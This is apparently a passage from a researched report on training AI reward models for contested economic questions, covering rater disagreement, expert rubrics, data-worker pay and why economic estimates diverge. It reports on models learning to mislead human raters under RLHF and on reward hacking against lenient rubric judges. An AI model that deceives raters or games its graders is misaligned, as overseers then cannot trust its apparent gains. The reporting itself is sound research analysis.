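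Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and let the language model reason in writing first. The language model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

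Their criticism of the programming task is milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. It also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that such cuts are common in practice and that they withheld the passages to imitate raters with no time to check a long article.

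That reply is somewhat persuasive as a description of hurried raters, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard training, and withholding the passage differs greatly from that. The programming result is the better evidence of the two. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

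The faulty experiment still illustrates the problem with contested questions. For the reading task, developers can give the reward model the passage, but no passage contains the answer to a question about the minimum wage. Research papers would help a reward model catch an invented statistic, but where the papers disagree, it could easily reward whichever argument sounds better.

### Better raters, more time and second reviews

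*HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that qualified raters are worth paying for. Reward models trained on its data scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, about ten points higher than earlier models. The dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessors, so the raters' qualifications may account for only part of the gain.

An economist will notice a miscalculated percentage that an ordinary rater misses, but expertise can also bring new disagreements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) found that experts assessing a model's answers disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores cannot resolve these differences.

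Giving raters more time helps when they could find the answer by looking for it. In the reading experiment, people who had three minutes to judge answers from the model before RLHF were wrong about 40% of the time, whereas groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. More time helps less when two economists disagree after both have spent years reading the same studies.

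Raters' written reasons have worked poorly as training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked raters to justify each preference, then trained reward models to write a justification before choosing an answer. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version that gave only its choice and 91.5 or more for conventional reward models trained on the same comparisons. Reasons may still help a validator distinguish a rater who disliked an answer's length from one who disputed its economics.

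Second reviews make ratings more consistent. For HelpSteer2, the Nvidia researchers and their supplier clarified the guidelines, had people review every rating at least twice and removed raters they did not trust. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and dropping the samples that were still disputed raised it to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of all ratings.

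The effort helped on questions with a clear right answer. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset at least ten times larger, scored 73.9. But one reason for removing a rater was consistently low agreement with the others, which could exclude a careful economist from a minority school as well as a careless rater. Wang, Dong and colleagues tolerated differences of up to two points because they recognised that some disagreement is a matter of opinion.

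A company can also hire more raters and let their errors cancel out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses projects that treated ratings as evidence about a fact, including Anthropic's work in 2022. Anthropic removed a few very poor raters but did not otherwise filter by agreement. It hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set of ratings.

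As with forum votes, only random errors cancel out. If economists split 60 to 40 because they start from different assumptions, a larger sample measures the split more accurately but doesn't show which side is right. The standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 economists to about half a point with 10,000.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach is to stop treating the minority's ratings as mistakes. Training on every rating instead of the majority's verdict is not enough, because an ordinary reward model still gives each answer a single score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the scores of two answers could identify the pairs that had divided the raters. They measured how often a method ranked a pair that raters disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and ordinary reward models trained on every rating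 scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2.

They then trained a reward model to predict each answer's average score and its variance, which measures how widely opinions of the answer are spread. The training data recorded whether each rater found an answer slightly or significantly better, which distinguishes the two cases that looked identical earlier. A hundred economists with a weak common preference would mostly say "slightly better", while two firmly opposed camps would each say "significantly better" about a different answer.

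The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer raters preferred as well as the ordinary models did. A version that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. A model with these modest scores would miss many divisive answers, but it could help a developer decide which answers to send to more raters.

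A developer who knows that an answer is divisive still has to decide what to train the model to say. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes methods that use separate preferences for different groups of people. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, favours the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest. The table shows how this could change the outcome, using invented scores from 0 to 1 and the same 60-40 split.

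| Answer on the minimum wage | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment will fall | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| Employment will not fall | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Sets out both views and the evidence for each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Training on the average favours the first answer, and training on the lowest score favours the third. The second rule doesn't depend on the size of each group, but somebody has to decide which groups count. A group that believes something plainly false can block a correct answer if it counts equally with the others. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that a method designed for diverse preferences may still select one answer and discard other acceptable ones.

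The model judges used in later training and testing can undo this work. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed, about the same as where they agreed (73.1 per cent). For unclear requests, another judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A model trained to ask such questions will therefore appear to have got worse when this judge scores it.

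When competent raters still disagree, more training, time and review can remove any errors that add to the dispute. Recording who gave each rating, how strongly and why at least preserves the disagreement for someone to deal with. The simplest response is to leave divisive pairs out of training, as the filters do and as Zhang and colleagues suggest developers could. But the reward model will then score answers about the minimum wage using what it learned from questions on which people agreed, much as a model trained on forum votes does.

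## Can checklists written by experts replace tests?

When an economist rates an answer about the minimum wage 4 out of 5, the score doesn't show whether the answer lost a point for its tone or its economics, and the next answer needs a new rating. With a rubric, the expert writes down in advance what a good answer to a particular question must and must not contain, and gives each item a weight. A model judge then checks every new answer against the list, so the expert does the work only once for each question, like a programmer writing a unit test.

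### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose a user asks how a new tariff on imported steel would affect employment. A tariff, which is a tax on imports, makes foreign steel more expensive. This may protect jobs at domestic steel mills, but firms that use steel to make cars or washing machines then pay more for it and may employ fewer people. Other countries may also retaliate with their own tariffs. The table shows a rubric that an economist might write for this question and how a judge might mark one answer, labeled answer A.

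| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold for answer A? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates jobs in steelmaking from jobs in firms that use steel | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives an estimate with a range | +3 | No | 0 |
| States what it assumes about retaliation | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Claims certainty about the net effect | −4 | No | 4 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scale AI, give the formula that turns these marks into a reward:

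R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k| (over all weights)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns the weight of each good thing it contains and each bad thing it avoids, and the total is divided by the most it could have earned. For answer A that is

(5 + 0 + 2 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14, or about 0.79.

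A blank answer would score 4/14 because it claims nothing with certainty. This is odd but harmless, because every answer to the question starts with the same four points, which cancel out when the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward.

The reward is as easy to use as the share of unit tests passed, and it can give different scores to answers that a pass-or-fail score would treat alike. But g_k comes from a language model reading a sentence, not from running a program. The rubric also doesn't assess the quality of the estimate, so an answer that made up a range of 10,000 to 50,000 lost jobs would earn the same three points as one that took its range from careful research.

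### When another economist sets the weights

Answer B gives an estimate with a range, states its assumptions about retaliation and avoids claiming certainty, but lumps all the jobs together. It earns 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 of 14 points, so answer A wins. A second economist accepts all four criteria but thinks a number is more useful to the reader than the distinction between the two kinds of jobs, and so swaps the weights of 5 and 3.

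| | First economist's weights | Second economist's weights | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 11/14 | 9/14 | 10/14 |
| Answer B | 9/14 | 11/14 | 10/14 |

If these two answers are the whole group, the first rubric gives A an advantage of +1/14 and B −1/14, and the second reverses the signs. Training pushes the model towards A or B depending on which economist the company hired, although both agree about what each answer contains. Averaging their weights produces a tie, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

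A larger disagreement would change the criteria themselves. An economist who thinks the evidence clearly shows that the tariff will destroy more jobs than it saves might consider it evasive not to say so. They would replace the penalty for certainty with four points for stating that conclusion. The formula can compute a score from that rubric equally well.

Adding up points also limits what an expert can express. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, define a rubric as a set of mutually independent units, but economists' standards often depend on each other. An estimate of job losses may be worth little unless the reader knows what it assumes about retaliation, yet the rubric awards three points for the estimate whether or not the answer states those assumptions. The economist could merge the two standards into one criterion worth five points, "gives an estimate with a range and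 states the assumptions behind it", but judges most often err on criteria with several parts, as the experiments below show.

### Who writes the criteria

The best-documented rubrics belong to benchmarks. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 5,000 conversations about health. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points. HealthBench divides an answer's net points by the highest possible total, so a medical equivalent of answer A would score 7/10 and a blank page would score zero. For any one question, this method ranks answers in the same order as Mahmoud and colleagues' formula. OpenAI also published HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version with 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed on.

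*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, covers finance and law. The company recruited 182 professionals who had a law degree, a qualification as a financial analyst or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work and 19,356 grading criteria, about 18 per task. Other experts then checked the criteria independently.

This kind of review can catch criteria that are vague, wrong or impossible to judge from the text. It works best where reviewers can check the criteria against a standard. Chen and colleagues cite PRBench as an example of rubrics based on professional standards, such as statutes and financial guidelines. A lawyer can look up whether a filing deadline is 30 days. Someone validating the steel rubric could confirm that answers should mention steel-using firms, since few economists would object, but could only offer another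 opinion on whether mentioning them deserves five points or three. A consensus version would keep only the criteria that everybody accepts, much as the filters on preference data drop divisive pairs.

Most of what outsiders know about rubrics written for training comes from the press, as with paid programming. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write a request, an ideal answer and the rubric that defines it. On one project at Mercor, which also recruits programmers, this took several hours per task. Others grade the rubrics, use them to score a chatbot's answers, or write out the reasoning that leads to the ideal answer. The workers usually don't know which laboratory they are working for.

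Dzieza reports that AI companies have together spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what makes work such as a financial analysis or an advertisement good, because there is no objective test for it. In one type of project, a team of bankers or consultants plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more documents, such as forecasts and meeting notes. A second team uses these documents to set tasks and write rubrics.

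Reported pay varies widely:

- Mercor's listings ran from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). The company's website claimed an average of $86 and daily payments of about $2 million.
- Surge AI, a rival, offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.
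- Handshake, a careers network for students, recruited more than 1,000 trainers in six months. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts pay for such work at $30 to $160 an hour, in fields that include finance, law and statistics.

Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor is valued at $10 billion and places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The work does seem to be part-time. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If it also pays out $2 million a day, the average worker receives around $470 a week, or five to six hours' pay at the average rate. Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 graduates, but that figure counts everyone it could call on, whether or not they are working.

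Working conditions can affect the rubrics. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said the demands rose while the pay and the time allowed fell. One retail expert's target time per task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, and nobody outside them knows how common it is.

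She needed such requests because laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their model fails. In software, a task the model fails is usually informative if the tests are fair. But on a contested question, a rubric writer can easily make the model fail by requiring a conclusion it doesn't reach. A worker who is short of time and sincerely believes that tariffs destroy jobs could write such a rubric without intending to cheat.

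### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether the extra structure of rubrics helps. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric written for each question, and compared several ways of turning the judge's marks into a reward. The best rubric method did up to 31 per cent better on HealthBench, and up to 7 per cent better on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, than models trained with a judge that rated each answer on a scale.

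Both figures are relative gains, so a 7 per cent gain on a score of 40 would be 2.8 points. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is arguably more impressive because that test is multiple choice and has an answer key. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics might do well on it without giving better medical advice. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped small judges most and narrowed the gap between small and large judges. That makes sense, because deciding whether an answer mentions retaliation is easier than deciding how good it is.

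Developers can also extract yes-or-no criteria from comments that raters have already written. Nvidia's *RLBFF* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, does this. If a rater writes that an answer is accurate but hard to follow, the method records "accuracy: yes" and "clarity: no", and trains a reward model to predict such verdicts. *RLBFF* reports that these reward models beat conventional ones trained on matched data, although training models to write out the raters' reasons had worked poorly at Nvidia. Developers can also choose which criterion the reward model should apply. Someone still has to decide whether clarity or accuracy matters more, but they can do so openly instead of leaving each rater to decide privately.

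The closest of these studies to economics comes from the investment company Vanguard. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper for a workshop at the finance conference ICAIF, wanted to train a model with very little of the experts' time. The model's job was to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. Experts graded only about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. From the explanations, the researchers made four criteria, with these weights:

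- keeps the meaning of the question, 0.35
- keeps or clarifies the names and other key details, 0.25
- adds terms that narrow the search, 0.25
- is a clean, single-line query, 0.15

A judge then gave each new rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones as the experts had. They added the rubric score to an automatic score for whether the search found documents containing the answer.

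Finer scores matter because, as in Olmo 3's training, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. If it succeeds one time in ten and the reward is only 1 or 0, every attempt in a group of eight will fail 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a pass-or-fail reward gave attempts different scores in only 6.5 per cent of groups. A graded version of the automatic score raised this to 41.4 per cent, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44 per cent.

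| Search method | Questions with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| The user's own words | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% |
| Rewriter trained on the graded automatic score | 71.9% |
| The same, plus the experts' rubric (best version) | 74.0% |

The rubric therefore helped in a way that finer automatic scores alone did not. The researchers emphasise a 6-point improvement, but they measured it against a rewriter that made searches worse. Compared with searching on the original question, the gain was about 2 points. Two judges that had no part in training and did not see the rubric also gave the final answers slightly higher marks.

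The researchers tested the method on Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions with known answers, rather than on the financial questions the paper's title suggests. The automatic part of the reward depended on those known answers. The experiment shows that a hundred expert judgements can improve a reward that already includes an automatic check. It doesn't show how well the rubric would work alone, as it would have to for a question about a steel tariff, where no such check exists. Bansal and colleagues warn that the method spreads the judgement of a few experts, including any blind spots, across everything the trained model does.

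### When the judge is too generous

Rubric training depends on the judge correctly deciding whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when the judge gets this wrong. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked some of the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks played no part in training.

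On medical answers the model wrote before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1 per cent. The weak judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten. These errors matter because training rewards the model for producing answers that the judge wrongly credits.

To see this happening, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 training steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

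| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The panel judged that nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent gains by the end of the medical run were not real. A credit counted as wrong only if all three members rejected it, so the true shares may be higher. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion weights produced almost the same rise.

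Part of the rise could be due to chance, which would be less worrying. An inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion that it missed in the previous round, even if the answer hasn't really changed. As genuine improvements become rarer, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new ones. But they would not make the model worse, and it did get worse on HealthBench, a separate test. With the weak judge, its score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so they can't say how much these results would vary between runs.

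They also had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The steel rubric can illustrate the four most common:

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion with several parts | 32.9% | Credits "an estimate with a range" for an estimate without a range |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the exact claim | 21.1% | Credits an assumption about retaliation because the answer mentions trade wars |
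| Fills in a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | Reads "steel will cost more" as a point about jobs in firms that use steel |
| Overlooks a missing reason or qualification | 16.6% | Credits "explains why steel-using firms may cut jobs" for an answer that says only that they may |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so better judges seem to make the same kinds of errors less often. Splitting a criterion into smaller parts should prevent the most common mistake, but the economist can then no longer give credit for an estimate only when its assumptions come with it.

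A laboratory that can't afford a panel needs some other way to notice that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. They show it the rubric, let it write an answer, and compute how likely it would have been to write the same answer without seeing the rubric:

gap = average of [ log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric) ]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it didn't reveal the problem. In programming, a hidden set of additional tests serves the same purpose more directly.

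### When the checklist leaves something out

Even with a perfect judge, a model can meet every criterion and still give a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the same model before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

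Their separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). The answers were much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Training with the weak judge reduced overall quality about twice as much as training with the strong judge in medicine, and several times as much in science. But even in the best case, the science model trained with the strong judge, panel members without the rubric preferred the trained version on only 37.6 per cent of questions.

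The judges without the rubric are also language models, and no physician confirmed that the untrained model's answers were better. But model judges usually favor longer answers, so that bias can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rubric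 weights and retraining the model.

These rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models, rather than experts, generated from sample answers. None of the weights were negative. HealthBench, which physicians wrote, devotes 22.5 per cent of its weight to correctness and omissions, so experts seem to do better, though most of their criteria also reward inclusion. In the steel rubric, the penalty for claiming certainty is 4 points out of 14, or 29 per cent, which would deter the one fault that the economist thought of. An answer could still cite an invented study, or put the distinction between the two kinds of jobs after six paragraphs on the history of steelmaking, without losing points.

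Creative writing shows a similar gap between reward and quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a model to write short stories. The model's reward rose steadily almost to the maximum, but its win rate against its original version did not improve consistently. They suggest having the judge compare two stories at a time instead of scoring each one, and adding a criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, before the model has had time to exploit the old ones. Each new criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

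This worked much better for fiction. The model won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with its original version, against 57.5 per cent for a model trained with a fixed rubric, and human readers preferred its stories 70.5 per cent of the time. Readers' enjoyment is a reasonable test of a story. Motwani and colleagues also improved HealthBench scores this way, but it's less clear that the method suits a question about tariffs. With four criteria, the newest would count for a half and the other three for a sixth each, so the weights would depend on the order in which the criteria were introduced, whatever the economist had intended.

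### Rubrics where tests exist

In software, researchers can compare a rubric with the tests it might replace. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before the Rollout Ends*, using coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified. In early experiments, they had a fairly weak model write a rubric for each task and used the rubric as the reward. They report that this gave only weak guidance and could not match training on test results, but they publish no figures for the comparison.

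They then used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and also gave it earlier attempts at each task with their test results. The model wrote criteria that distinguished the successes from the failures. They kept a new version of a rubric only if it agreed with the tests more often than the previous version. During training, the agent stopped after 40 steps and the judge scored the unfinished attempt, so there was no need to finish the task or run any tests.

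The agent trained this way solved 51.6 per cent of new tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent for one trained on test results and 44.5 per cent before training. It also used about half as much text during training. The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the researchers' margins of error do not include the variation between training runs. It is still a good result for rubrics, but the method relied on tests, because the rubrics summarised what the tests had shown.

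The rubrics often disagreed with the tests. When one attempt passed and another failed, the rubric ranked the passing one higher 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the disagreement must be error by the judge. In other cases the rubric may be the better measure, since an agent can find the right part of the program and still fail the test over a detail, and many tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

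Rubrics written without looking at any attempts did less well. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used several methods to choose the best of eight finished attempts. In one, a model read the issue and the code and then wrote a checklist. This method gave several attempts the same top score on 57 or 89 per cent of tasks, depending on which agent had made them, so it often failed to identify the best one. A judge that directly applied a fixed checklist of agents' behaviour, taken from the OpenHands study of real users, did no better than picking at random. The economist who writes a steel rubric before seeing any answers may face the same difficulty, and answers can easily tie on four criteria.

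In its rubrics, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to choose sensible criteria but give too much weight to secondary ones. The researchers therefore searched for the weights that agreed best with the test results. This raised the rubrics' accuracy on held-out attempts from 66.4 to 72.9 per cent without changing the criteria. They could correct the weights because the tests had already sorted the attempts into successes and failures. Economists would need a similar record of tariff answers that turned out to be right or wrong to settle whether a criterion deserves five points or three.

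## Why can economists not settle an answer as engineers can?

Laboratories can hire economists to review a model's answers, and some economists already do this work. A good reviewer will catch a miscalculated tax, an invented study, or a confusion between falling prices and falling inflation. Disagreements between good reviewers are harder to resolve. Two engineers can usually settle a dispute about a sorting function by running it, but two economists who disagree about the minimum wage have no similarly easy test that both would accept before knowing the result.

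### Five kinds of question

How much this matters depends on the question.

| Kind of question | Example | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or definition | If the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent and employment falls by 2 per cent, what is the ratio? | Arithmetic, or an official definition | Whether the wage rise caused the fall |
| Theorem | Can a minimum wage raise employment in a town with one employer? | A proof | Whether a real town resembles the one in the proof |
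| Estimate from data | How did a new law change the share of people in full-time work? | Rerunning the analysis, varying the method, collecting new data | Which method is right |
| Forecast | How fast will the American economy grow in the years to 2030? | Waiting | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Policy advice | Should the government raise the minimum wage? | The other four checks, for the facts involved | How to weigh one group's gain against another's loss |

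Calculations and definitions are as easy to check as most code. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and, usually, have been looking for it. A reviewer can look up that definition and mark down an answer that counts retired people as unemployed.

Theorems take longer to check, but a proof can settle them. Suppose a town has only one employer. To attract L workers, it has to pay all of them 5 + L/10 dollars an hour, and each worker produces goods worth $15 an hour. The company's hourly profit is

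L × (15 − 5 − L/10) = 10L − L²/10

which is highest when it hires 50 people at $10. If the government then sets a minimum wage of $12, 70 people are willing to work. Each brings in $3 more than they cost, so the company hires them all. It stops there because hiring a 71st person would mean raising everyone's wage, at an extra cost of about $19. The minimum wage has therefore raised employment from 50 to 70.

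If many companies compete for the same workers, the standard model gives the opposite result, and a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment. Each result follows from its assumptions, so two economists can accept both proofs and still disagree about how much competition employers face in a particular city, which they can only investigate with data.

### The outcome nobody can observe

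To measure how a wage rise affected a city's restaurants, an economist needs two numbers:

effect = employment with the rise − employment without the rise

Economists can observe a city after it raises its minimum wage, but they can't observe the same city in the same month without the rise, so they have to estimate that case from other data. A common method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the city with the change in a similar place that did not raise its minimum wage.

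Suppose restaurant employment in the city falls from 1,000 to 980 after the rise. The table shows what three economists would conclude if each compared the city with a different one that also started with 1,000 jobs. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison city | Employment there afterwards | Estimated effect of the wage rise |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest city | 990 | 10 jobs lost |
| A city of the same size | 1,010 | 30 jobs lost |
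| A city with the same industries | 960 | 20 jobs gained |

Each economist can give a sensible reason for their choice and has done the arithmetic correctly. Looking at how the cities changed in earlier years would help show which comparison is best, but it can't show what would have happened this time.

More cases would help too, but there are often very few. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. Cities and states provide more cases of minimum-wage rises, but a recession affects many of them at once, so the fifty states aren't fifty separate experiments. Economists do run randomised experiments on some questions, such as whether job training works, by assigning places by lottery, but no government will impose a steel tariff on a randomly chosen half of the country.

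An estimate that is right for one place can also be wrong for another. Raising the minimum wage from $7 to $8 in a booming city might eliminate no jobs, while raising it to $15 in a poor region might eliminate many. An estimate that was right in 1995 may also be out of date now, as an old Stack Overflow answer can be.

### The same data in many hands

Economists might disagree only because they use different data or because some are better at the job. Several studies have tested this by giving many researchers the same data and the same question.

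In *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics* (Huntington-Klein, Arenas and colleagues, 2021), seven economists investigated whether laws keeping children in school until 16 had reduced teenage births in the United States. They all used census data and a table of state laws that the organisers supplied. Their estimates ranged from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

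No two economists analysed the same number of women. The smallest sample had about 830,000 and the largest 4.3 million, partly because one economist left out women without children and another included women outside the specified ages. When the organisers applied one simple statistical model to all seven datasets, the estimates still ranged from −2.3 to +1.8 points, so differences in data preparation were enough to change the direction of the answer.

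Some of these decisions would never appear in a published paper. The table of laws listed Ohio's school-leaving age as 18 in every year except 1944, where it listed 8, probably a misprint. Only one of the seven corrected it. Several others noticed it but thought changing it might go against the instructions.

In the same project, seven economists examined whether men became more likely to work for themselves when they turned 65 and qualified for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Six of their estimates were close together. Because the project was small and some of the variation came from misread instructions, the project doesn't show how often economists disagree this much.

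Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, with 146 research teams. Most participants had doctorates, and nearly all had published research. The teams studied DACA, an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children work legally, and estimated how much it changed the chance that eligible people worked full time.

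Each team answered three times, with less freedom each time. In the first round, teams could use almost any method on a large government survey. In the second, the organisers specified which groups to compare. In the third, they also supplied prepared data. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, leaving out one team that misunderstood the task.

| | Free choice of method | Specified groups | Specified groups and prepared data |
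|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | −4.9 | −39 | −81 |
| A quarter of teams were below | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| A quarter of teams were above | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Highest estimate | 66 | 85 | 65 |
| Median number of people analysed | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |

In the first round, most teams found a positive and fairly small effect, but their estimates differed by more than their margins of error suggested. The median standard error was 0.7 points, so a typical team would have reported a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Someone who read only that team's paper would not know that a quarter of the teams had found an effect below 1.4 points and another quarter had found one above 5.1.

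Agreement got slightly worse in the second round, mainly because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Every team should have found the same number of eligible people, but the middle half of the teams reported between about 6,000 and 16,000. A unit test could catch that kind of mistake, so some of the apparent disagreement between economists comes from faulty code.

The prepared data removed most of these differences, and the middle half of the estimates moved closer together. But a few extreme answers remained, and the overall fall in variance was not statistically significant. The organisers did not check the teams' reports against their code, so some of the extreme answers may be reporting mistakes.

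The median estimate also rose from 3.0 to 5.0 as the organisers made more of the decisions. A shared method can bring economists' estimates closer together, but whoever chooses the method also influences the estimate they agree on, much as whoever sets the weights in a rubric influences which answer scores highest. Economists don't know whether 3 or 5 is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe how many of these immigrants would have worked full time without the programme.

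Huntington-Klein and Portner found no sign that experience or peer review affected the estimates. The peer review was mild, because teams could ignore the comments and most did not revise their work. The project paid $2,000 to each team that finished, nearly $300,000 in total, and the teams produced a range of answers to the same question.

### Repeating published research

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) defines three ways a published result can hold up. A result is reproducible if the original data and code produce it again, robust if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it appears in new data.

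Testing whether a result is reproducible is much like running a program. In a sample of 110 papers, 79 of them in economics, independent researchers could reproduce published results about 85 per cent of the time. Fewer results held up when researchers made different choices in the analysis. In economics, 71 per cent of the statistically significant estimates (those that would be unlikely if there were no real effect) stayed significant and in the same direction, but only 45 per cent did when researchers changed how the outcome was measured.

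These rates may be optimistic, because all the papers came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More experienced researchers also found fewer results robust, perhaps because they knew where to look for weaknesses. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers more fields. At least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each of 100 studies, and the paper concludes that nobody should assume a result from a single analysis is robust.

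New data can give a more independent test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* gives the rate for economics as 42.5 per cent, the lowest of the six fields.

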